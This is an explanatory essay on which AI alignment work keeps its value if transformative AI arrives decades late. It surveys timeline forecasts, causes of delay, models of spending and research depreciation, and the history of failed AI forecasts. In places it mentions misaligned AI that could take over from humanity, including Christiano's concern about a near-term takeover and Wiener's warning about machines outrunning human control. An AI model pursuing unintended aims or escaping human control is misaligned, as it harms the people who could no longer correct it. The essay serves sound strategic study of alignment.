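# Which AI alignment work keeps its value if transformative AI comes decades late

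## What a decades-late arrival means and what could cause it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Most people in the field worry that someone will build AI powerful enough to do enormous damage if its aims are wrong, and they think the methods for getting those aims right have to exist before then. When they expect such AI to arrive therefore shapes nearly everything they do. A researcher who expects it in 2028 studies the models of 2026, talks to current officials and spends money fast, while one who expects it in 2055 might train students or work on mathematics instead. In late 2026, much of the field is working to a deadline only a few years off. If that deadline is wrong by decades, some of the work will still be useful when powerful AI arrives and some will be useless, depending on the kind of work and on why the AI came late.

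### The basic terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes civilisation about as much as doubling the rate of technological progress would, or that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims nobody intended. The definition is loose, because there is no agreed measure of technological progress and people will probably argue for years over whether a particular system "could" take over. It is still the right thing to plan around, because safety work that is ready only after transformative AI arrives will probably be too late. Forecasters often prefer milestones that are easier to check, but then have to guess how long before or after transformative AI those milestones will come.

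A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, properly given as a spread of probability over many years, though people tend to quote a single year. The title of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) of how superhuman AI might arrive, looks like a single-year prediction. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians (the year by which they thought arrival as likely as not) were somewhat later. The medians were later because AI cannot arrive in the past but can arrive almost arbitrarily late, which gives the spread a long tail of later years. Forecasters also use different events to define arrival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six, including the first system with some particular skill, the first large effects on the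 physical world, and the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

A paradigm is the dominant way of building AI systems in a given period. Decades ago programmers wrote the rules by hand, whereas today companies train large language models on enormous amounts of text. Paradigms matter here because many safety methods work for only one of them.

Transformative AI counts as late for a piece of work if it comes twenty or more years after the date people planned that work for. For a project aimed at 2028, an arrival in 2048 or later is late, while for a research programme aimed at 2050, an arrival in 2050 is on time. The threshold is high because a slip of three or four years would leave most of the same companies, officials and methods in place. Twenty years is more than twice the age of the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that underlies today's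 language models.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The case for an early date got much stronger in the autumn of 2026. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. It reviewed internal performance data, staffing and computing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace and that extra computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

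Estimates around that doubling range from a speed-up of 1.1 times to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes models from other companies. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative.

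Forecasters reacted within days. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, with each better model speeding up work on the next, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. At the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which would outperform the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, arrives before 2028.

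They got to 2027 in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent trend in "research taste" (a model's judgement about which research is worth doing) gives July or September 2027. Their other simple extrapolations, such as one from the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimates, the median is February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they say METR's study of a single company was the biggest influence on the update.

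The same forecasts also moved a lot within one year. In April, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates only slightly earlier than before. Even the fastest of the group's model forecasts then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the speed-up the group now infers from METR. Forecasters who underestimated progress this badly over three months could also overestimate it. Mowshowitz accepts the shift towards earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

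The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gives a very different picture. LEAP regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong track records. In the survey wave reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Institute asked in what year more than half of the panel will accept that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional by 2025 standards on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

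The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. The panel's superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave 2047. News reports on this kind of survey usually give the 2050 date without the condition. Multiplying by the 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though these figures are approximate because medians of separate answers do not strictly multiply. So the typical expert on the panel leans towards expecting no AGI, in this sense, by 2050.

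Two things suggest those dates are slightly too late. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, half a year before METR's findings. Its forecast of AI progress on software tasks was also too slow. The Institute asked what length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

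Much of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 dates comes from how each milestone is defined. A superhuman AI researcher only has to master one occupation inside one company, at any cost the company will accept. LEAP's definition of AGI requires mastery of every desk job and availability for sale at a tolerable price, and most of a panel must agree that the system qualifies. Anthropic or OpenAI could build a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and keep it in-house, and LEAP's criteria could still go unmet for years.

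Different definitions do not explain the whole gap between the forecasts. On skill alone, top-expert-dominating AI is a harder standard than the 90th-percentile professional, yet Lifland and colleagues give it at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the LEAP figures imply about 20% for AGI by 2039. The main disagreement is over whether automated AI researchers would soon produce AI that can do nearly everything else, as Lifland and colleagues expect. Someone who doubts this can accept everything METR found and still forecast a date in the 2040s.

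For alignment work aimed at about 2028, a late arrival is unlikely on the AI Futures Project's forecasts but close to the central outcome on the LEAP panel's. People don't have to doubt short timelines to plan for a late arrival. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, but he still calls a plan bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen that year and has no fallback if they take longer.

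### Five causes of delay

Alignment work that keeps its value through one kind of twenty-year delay may lose it in another. For example, a method for inspecting language models is very useful if governments stop language models from advancing, but of little use if the field abandons them.

A technical stall happens if current methods reach a limit and further progress requires a new paradigm. The best evidence for one comes from tasks without a clear right answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended work. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Much of METR's evidence for acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers, so a company could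 double its pace on those and still stall on others. A twenty-year stall is hard to believe because people would be searching for the next paradigm the whole time, with far better research tools than anyone had for the last one. A five-year stall is much easier to imagine. After a long stall, transformative AI would be an unfamiliar kind of machine. By then, people would have long been used to language models and might have stopped listening to those who once warned about them. A long stall would therefore favour theory that assumes little about how a system works inside, and people who can start again on a new design.

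A funding collapse, in which investment in AI falls sharply, is easier to picture because the strain is already visible. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. The Bank thinks these commitments could come under strain if investors lower their expectations of AI revenue. Those expectations have swung repeatedly. In one week of November, Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in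 market value before prices partly recovered.

The Bank is concerned with the financial system, and a crash that hurts banks may not delay AI for long. The data centres, chips and published research would still exist if their owners went bankrupt. A collapse alone would probably delay AI by years. A delay of decades would likely also require a technical stall, so that returning investors found nothing new to fund. If the stall was mild, transformative AI would probably still descend from today's models, though different companies would lead and hardware would be much cheaper. Methods for language models would then hold their value fairly well, as would public results and freely available tools. A safety group's private access to a company that no longer exists would be worth nothing.

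A deliberate slowdown is a delay imposed by law, treaty or agreement among developers. People with the earliest forecasts often call for one. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they do not think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months at the current pace and wants a pause until alignment and security have improved a lot. Their short forecasts are therefore partly conditional on no such slowdown happening.

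A twenty-year slowdown would be very hard to maintain, since it would have to survive several changes of government in every country that mattered. If it held, the technology when transformative AI arrived would resemble that of 2026 more closely than after any other long delay. The paradigm would be much the same, researchers would have had capable models to study throughout, and governments would have experience overseeing AI development. That favours detailed work on present-day models, methods for verifying compliance with the agreement, and research that needs the extra years.

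War or another catastrophe could also stop AI development, by destroying chip factories and power supplies or by giving governments more urgent things to pay for. The conflict in the Middle East has been a much smaller shock. The Bank of England reported in 2026 that it had continued to disrupt energy markets and supply chains and had pushed up energy prices and interest rates, but that AI investment was still supporting global growth. A delay of decades would take something far worse, such as a great-power war that wrecked chip production in East Asia and kept the world from rebuilding it. Transformative AI would then arrive in a poorer and more suspicious world, quite possibly from a military programme, and many of today's institutions and experts would be gone. Knowledge written down plainly and stored in many places would keep its value best, while treaties and relationships between rival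 countries would lose the most.

The remaining cause is slow effects, where capable AI exists but society takes decades to change around it. Kapoor and colleagues give the clearest reasoning for this, though they argue about pace and do not set a date. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the speed of social transformation more than progress in capabilities will. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. They reject both the view that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks and the view that existing institutions are fixed, and they ask, for instance, whether drug testing itself could be faster. Narayanan and Kapoor published an earlier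 version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet. Electricity is a useful comparison for timing, as factories took about four decades after the first power stations to reorganise around it.

If AI's effects come slowly, the two parts of the definition of transformative AI can be met at different times. Laboratories, regulators and firms limit how soon technological progress can double, but they might not limit how soon an AI could take over if it is misaligned. People who fear takeover most will therefore say that slow institutions delay the benefits without reducing the danger. Kapoor and colleagues respond with a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and they call resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected. If they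 are right about the pace, people will have lived with powerful AI for decades by the time transformative AI arrives, through many accidents and several rounds of regulation. That favours laws and institutions that people can revise as they learn, and alignment methods that developers keep using and repairing on each new generation of systems.

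## How early work gains or loses value while it waits

A good safety result published in 2026 may lose its value if nobody needs it until 2051. The kind of AI it describes may disappear, people may forget the result, or somebody may find the same thing in 2040 with much better tools. Other early work becomes more valuable as it waits. A course that trains good researchers, some of whom go on to teach, may have done far more by 2051 than it had by 2030. A long wait therefore changes which kinds of work are worth doing first.

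### Ord's account of early and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asks when an hour of work against threats to humanity's survival or long-term future does the most good. He begins with what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant problems less clearly than near ones, so they aim early work badly. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have been a better use of her time, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Her choice was reasonable, but she would have achieved more by waiting until she could see what needed doing. Other things being equal, this makes later work worth more.

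Four effects favour earlier work, including course setting and self-improvement. Course setting means noticing that a community is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it, which is more valuable the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers education, better management and anything else that lastingly improves what a person or organisation can do. Ord also includes political influence if it lasts and needs little upkeep.

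Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Money invested at a few per cent a year after inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people who then recruit others can increase labour much faster, and Ord thinks an hour spent on this early could well produce a hundred hours of labour later. He expects this growth to level off once a movement has reached the people most easily persuaded, and he warns that growing too fast can change the movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

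The last effect is serial depth, the number of steps that people must take one after another. Builders can't start the tenth storey before the ninth, however many workers they have. If a research problem has many such steps, someone has to start early. Ord is less sure of this factor than of the others, because the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

Some alignment researchers assume a far longer chain of sequential work. Nate Soares's *A note about differential technological development* gives a toy model in which aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Large teams can do 900 of those in parallel five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer leaves those four pieces unfinished, however many people join. Soares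 made up the numbers for illustration. The need to do work in sequence is hardly a reason to start alignment research decades ahead if the longest chain takes two years, but it outweighs nearly everything else if the chain takes 25.

Ord concludes that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth early on, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. He gives no calculation for either figure. He had in mind a wait of roughly 25 to 35 years, because experts in a then-recent survey had given median dates of 2040 or 2050 for human-level AI. His guesses therefore apply to a delay of decades, like the one considered here.

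He also accepted that some early research on specific risks is worth doing. It can show whether a risk is real, make the subject respectable enough for universities, and give a movement something concrete to raise money for. Each of these helps to steer later work or to grow the field. An alignment paper from 2026 might matter in 2051 because of the people it drew into the field, even if nobody had used its method for years.

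Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, giving a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% range of three to 100 years away. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results, such as a book, keeps about 80% of its expected value. He thinks people in the field underrate such projects. But he now adds that fewer people work on AI safety today than will later, which is a reason to do direct work early. He thinks this reason sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late.

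### A model of money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned similar considerations into a model that a funder can run. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to save. With their default guesses filled in, the three stocks change like this:

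- Yearly change in money = returns on savings − research spending − influence spending
- Yearly change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × (research stock)
- Yearly change in influence = c × (influence spending)^0.2 × (influence stock)^0.3 − 0.25 × (influence stock)

The last term in the research and influence equations is depreciation, the share of the stock that stops being useful each year. In the equations as given here, a positive rate always means a loss. Cook and Corlouer's signs are inconsistent, and putting their guess for influence's depreciation rate into their printed equation makes influence grow by 25% a year.

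Because the powers are below one, extra spending has diminishing returns. Doubling the research done in a given year takes about ten times the money, so spreading research over many years gets more done for the same money. This is a soft version of serial depth, since enough money can still compress decades of work into one year. The 0.3 on the influence stock means that existing influence makes it easier to gain more. The factor c stands for competition and starts at 1 in 2015. Cook and Corlouer put it at 0.6 by 2022 and expect it to fall to 0.02, at which point a unit of influence costs fifty times what it did in 2015. On their guesses, a funder whose influence has decayed has to pay far more to replace it.

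Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness (S), in which each can partly make up for a lack of the other. The chance of success if AI arrives in a given year is then

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

where S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and k sets how steeply the odds change around it. The curve is S-shaped. A little preparation does almost nothing for a funder who is very far from ready, the same effort does a lot in the middle, and it does little again near the top. The funder doesn't know when AI will arrive, so the model multiplies the chance of success in each year by the probability of arrival in that year and adds up the results. It also discounts the future by 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

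Cook and Corlouer then used a computer to search for the best spending schedule. The table gives the average share of capital the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022. Some hard cases have ranges because their write-up gives different figures in different passages.

| Median arrival | Easy | Medium | Hard |
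|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

A later median date for transformative AI lowers the best spending rate in every case, most of all when the problem is hard. A funder who is far from ready and has decades to wait does better to let the money grow until it can pay for enough work to climb the steep part of the curve. The spending schedule also matters less when the date is late. At medium difficulty, the best schedule beats a flat 4% a year by 39% with a 2030 median, but by only 12% with a 2050 median. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the gain is under 2%, so a funder in that position has little reason to worry about the rate.

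Even the lowest figures in the table are above the 3% or less that funders were spending in 2022. When Cook varied nearly all the inputs at random, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. A simpler model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives much lower rates. If the median arrival date for AI is ten years away, the funder spends 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that if AI has not arrived. If the median is a century away, the funder spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. In both models, funders spend more slowly if they expect to wait longer, but the rates differ, which is a good reason not to treat any one percentage as advice.

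Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to Ord's distinction. It divides the community's resources into those that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and those that perish, such as safety measures built into current systems or favours from officials. They guess that perishable work loses half its value in about 17 months. In the model, if the median forecast for transformative AI is 2040 or 2050, the community should use no more than about 3% of its capacity a year on perishable work. With a 2030 median, the figure is 5–10%.

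### What is left after 25 years

If a stock of research or influence depreciates at a constant rate d, the share of its value left after t years is e^(−dt), and its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its value, is 0.69/d. Cook and Corlouer guess that research depreciates at 3% a year, which gives a half-life of 23 years, and that influence depreciates at 25% a year, which gives 2.8 years.

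If nobody added to the stocks of research and influence from 2026 to 2051, about 47% of the research would still be useful at the end, but only 0.2% of the influence would remain. A community that grew by 10% a year over the same period would be about eleven times its original size, which happens to be close to Ord's guess about the value of early growth.

The result for influence holds across Cook and Corlouer's 90% range for its decay rate, which runs from 15% to 300% a year. Even at 15%, only about 2% is left after 25 years, so influence gained for its own sake in 2026 is close to worthless if transformative AI arrives in 2051, unless somebody maintains it. But they count both personal contacts at AI companies and laws already passed as "influence", and there is no strong reason to think those fade at the same rate.

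Cook and Corlouer's figure for research is much less certain. If research loses between 1% and 20% of its value each year, anything from 78% to under 1% remains after 25 years. The growth figure depends on nothing going wrong over that period. In their second model, the community's capacity eventually grows by 20% a year, which would multiply it by 95 over 25 years. It is hard to believe that growth would continue that long without reaching Ord's plateau. Money can also be lost suddenly. More than half of the wealth that Cook and Corlouer counted in October 2022 belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the following month.

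Cook and Corlouer also asked what share of research on current language models would still be useful if AI did not arrive until 2050. They guessed between 1% and 30%. Over the 28 years from 2022, the 1% guess implies a loss of about 16% a year, or a half-life of 4 years, and the 30% guess implies a loss of about 4% a year, or a half-life of 16 years. They divided by 38 years instead of 28 and printed the same rate, 12%, for both guesses. Dividing by 38 should have given about 3% for the 30% guess, which is also the rate they chose for research as a whole, though this may be a coincidence. A 3% rate would leave 43% of the research useful after 28 years, well above the 30% in their best case for language-model research.

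The two guesses are compatible if much of the research that existed in 2022 had nothing to do with language models, but that doesn't describe the field well in 2026. For work on the internals or behaviour of today's models, the recomputed loss of 4–16% a year is the better guess, and it leaves 34% to 2% of the work's value after 25 years.

A constant rate also doesn't show whether the loss is gradual or sudden. An average survival of 47% could mean that every result keeps about half its use, or that there is a 47% chance that everything stays useful and a 53% chance that a new paradigm makes all of it worthless. Spreading research across methods that would not all fail together would help in the second case but do little against steady decay.

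Research may also lose value because of technical progress more than because time passes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of when AI developers should pause, assumes that safety knowledge loses value as AI development advances. In that model, delaying a pause to do safety research is worthwhile only if stronger models make the research more productive and knowledge gained earlier would have lost value. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a paper on how much computing power to give to safety work, assumes in its baseline that safety knowledge never loses value. That assumption is reasonable for a transition lasting months but much too optimistic for one lasting decades.

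If progress rather than time makes research outdated, today's methods would lose much less value from 25 years of deliberate slowdown than from an equally long technical stall that ended in a new paradigm.

### Work that others would have done

A result depreciates when it becomes less useful. Redundancy is a separate loss that occurs when others would have produced the same result before anyone needed it. A proof published in 2026 may be just as useful in 2051, but if a university group would otherwise have found it in 2035, the original author has added very little to what is known when transformative AI arrives.

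The losses from redundancy and depreciation compound. If, for illustration, there is a 5% chance each year that somebody else would have produced a given result, then after 25 years the chance that nobody would have is about 28%. Multiplying this by the 47% of value that remains after depreciation, on Cook and Corlouer's figures, leaves 13% of the original value. Ord's guess of "less than a tenth" is lower than 3% annual depreciation alone would give, but it is not surprising for a wait this long, because he also counted redundancy, better tools and the danger of working on the wrong risk.

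Cook and Corlouer leave redundancy out of their main equations, where research comes only from the funder's own spending. They say this is probably the model's biggest weakness, especially for people who expect a long wait. The omission is harmless if outsiders do little safety research, but if they do a lot, the funder's schedule barely matters because the work will get done anyway. They suggest some patches, none of which works well. Letting the research stock grow by itself makes it explode, because the growth compounds. Raising the discount rate treats outside success as a random event, but a funder would see it coming and change plans.

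The problem has got worse since 2022. AI companies and governments now do their own safety research, and AI systems do a growing share of the companies' research. Over 25 years, these systems might well repeat much of today's work with little effort. Ord's argument from neglect has the same problem. An extra researcher is valuable if transformative AI arrives soon, because few people work in the field today. But if it arrives in 2051, the much larger field Ord expects will have had decades to find whatever that researcher found.

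Redundancy reduces the value of early work least when that work changes what other people do. If a result persuades outsiders to take up a problem, part of what they later produce is due to that result. Redundancy also takes less value from work at the start of a long chain of steps. Taking the first step five years before anyone else would have can move every later step forward by five years. When many steps must be done in order, those years may determine whether the last one gets finished.

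### Measured rates for business research

Nobody has measured how fast alignment research loses its value, so the alignment rates above are all opinion. Cook says some of the model's inputs got about five minutes' thought, and that Corlouer does not necessarily endorse them. Economists have estimated how fast research done by businesses loses value, which gives a rough check on the alignment rates.

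*Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Li and Hall, 2016) estimates how fast business research loses value, using official American figures on research spending and sales from 1987 to 2007. It assumes that firms set research budgets to maximise expected profit, and so should do more research if it pays off for many years. The estimated depreciation rate is the one that best explains the budgets firms actually chose. For software it is 30.8% a year, which means the research loses half its value in under two years. The rates are 36.3% for computers, 29.5% for scientific research and development firms (mostly biotechnology), and 11.2% for pharmaceuticals, where patents and other barriers keep rivals out.

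Those estimates depend heavily on the economist's assumptions. Li and Hall estimate that car research depreciates at 73.3% if research earns a typical return of 8.9%, but at 11.9% if it earns 1%. In the earlier studies they collect, estimates for drug research range from minus 11%, meaning that the research gains value with age, to 100%.

A more direct method, based on survey data about the revenue from Australian inventions, gives much slower decay. *Econometric evidence on the depreciation of innovations* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2018) estimates a rate of 2–7% a year. An earlier version, *Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate*, estimated 1–5%, with losses of 8–9% in the first two years. These inventions were all the subject of patent applications, so they probably kept their value better than the average research project.

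Both studies measure private profit, which is a poor proxy for the usefulness of safety research. When a rival copies a firm's discovery, the firm's profit falls, so its research counts as depreciated even though more people are using it. Alignment researchers mostly want others to copy their work. The depreciation rates for business research are therefore probably too high for alignment research, at least where the loss comes from competition rather than obsolescence.

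Citation data avoid the problem of profit and are available for AI research itself. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) found that citations to papers on language processing peak a year after publication and then fall with a half-life of about four years. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, looked at about 300,000 papers in 15 fields and found that the average age of works cited in AI papers dropped from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. They attribute the drop to AI researchers producing new knowledge ever faster, and reject the idea that the field is especially biased against old work. In a fast-growing field most papers are recent, so the average cited work would be fairly new even if nothing went out of date. People also stop citing ideas that have become standard. Papers therefore probably stay useful for longer than a four-year half-life implies,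 though that figure is very close to the pessimistic end of Cook and Corlouer's guess about language-model research.

| Stock | Loss per year | Half-life | Left after 25 years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research of all kinds | 3% | 23 years | 47% | Opinion |
| Research on current language models | 4–16% | 4–16 years | 2–34% | Opinion |
| Influence over AI developers | 25% | 2.8 years | 0.2% | Opinion |
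| Revenue from Australian inventions | 2–7% | 10–34 years | 16–60% | Survey data |
| Pharmaceutical research | 11% | 6 years | 5% | Model fitted to data |
| Software research | 31% | 2 years | 0.01% | Model fitted to data |
| Citations to language-processing papers | 16% | 4 years | 1% | Counted |

The 3% guess for safety research is at the slow end of the table, next to successful inventions and far from software. The guess might be right for mathematics or general arguments about risk, but it looks too optimistic for experiments on particular AI systems, which are closer to software in how quickly their subject changes.

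Li and Hall also report related work finding that organisational capital, a firm's accumulated know-how and ways of working, depreciates much more slowly than research in the same high-tech industries. This fits Ord's view that early effort should go into developing people and organisations, as long as the organisation survives the wait.

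## What became of safety work after earlier forecasts of AI failed

Forecasts of AI have failed before, and a few people had already worked on making AI safe. What happened to their work is a small check on the decay rates guessed above.

### Errors in both directions

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, was among the first to put dates on very powerful AI. Muehlhauser (2016), a study done for the funder Open Philanthropy, tracks how Good's dates changed. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, multiplied or divided by one and a half. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, would more likely than not exist before 2000. In 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away, compared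 with 20 in his 1959 guess.

Good (1965) predicted the kind of machine much better than its date. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he expected vast artificial neural networks that would learn through positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language with ease, which is a fair description of the systems of 2026. A forecaster can therefore be right about the paradigm and still be decades wrong about the date.

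The roboticist Hans Moravec is a less clear case. His date for human-level machines slipped by about two to twelve years. His 1988 book *Mind Children* implied a wait of 40 or 50 years, depending on the passage, for machines that could match or surpass people. By 1995 he was telling *Wired*, in an article excerpted by Elon University, that robots would outdo people at every job by around 2040. One version of the story says he moved the date by thirty years, from 2010 to 2040, but 2010 was his 1988 date for a $10 million supercomputer with the raw power of a brain. He expected the same power in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030, a forecast that Gwern (2026) calls remarkably accurate.

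Moravec's nearer-term forecasts failed more clearly. In *Rise of the Robots*, written around 1999, he expected person-sized robots to be dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish by 2010.

Some of the most famous failed forecasts are also less embarrassing than their reputation suggests. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years. But Muehlhauser points out that Simon also described the jobs where people would keep an economic advantage, so it isn't clear that he meant general human-level AI. *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level systems within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take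 more than 50.

Researchers learned from the failed forecasts. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to one narrow job such as configuring computer orders. A collection of published forecasts contains only three for human-level AI between 1971 and 1992.

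More recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, putting AI too far away. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecast for artificial general intelligence fell from 50 years away in 2020 to about five years away in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. But by February 2026, forecasters gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2033, two years later than their estimate a year earlier.

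In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) assessed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem in about 2054, but it did so in September 2026.

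Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close to the results on four of five benchmarks, all except hacking tasks. Levermore (2023) checked a 2016 survey of experts and judged that text generation and coding had advanced faster than predicted, and robotics and game playing more slowly.

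Scores like these cover only a year or a few years, so they can't settle whether today's dates for transformative AI are right. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that older forecasts of ten years or more were often too vague to score. Concluding from the past two years that AI now always arrives earlier than forecast would be as rash as concluding from the 1960s that it always arrives later, which would have led to bad forecasts since 2020.

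### Wiener and Good: a warning without a method

Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician known for cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people could lose control of a machine that was faster than they were but no cleverer, because it might finish before they understood what it was doing. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

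Wiener's 1960 paper drew on real programs as well as fairy tales. After 10 to 20 hours of training, draughts programs of the time could already beat the people who wrote them. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known one, answered in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, and any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Samuel missed Wiener's point that programmers may give an instruction whose consequences they don't want. In later comments, he still preferred an earlier and calmer Wiener paper to the one from 1960 (Samuel, 1981, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*).

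Good's contribution was shorter. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion", so the first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. He didn't explain how to make the machine docile, and most of the long paper is about memory and meaning.

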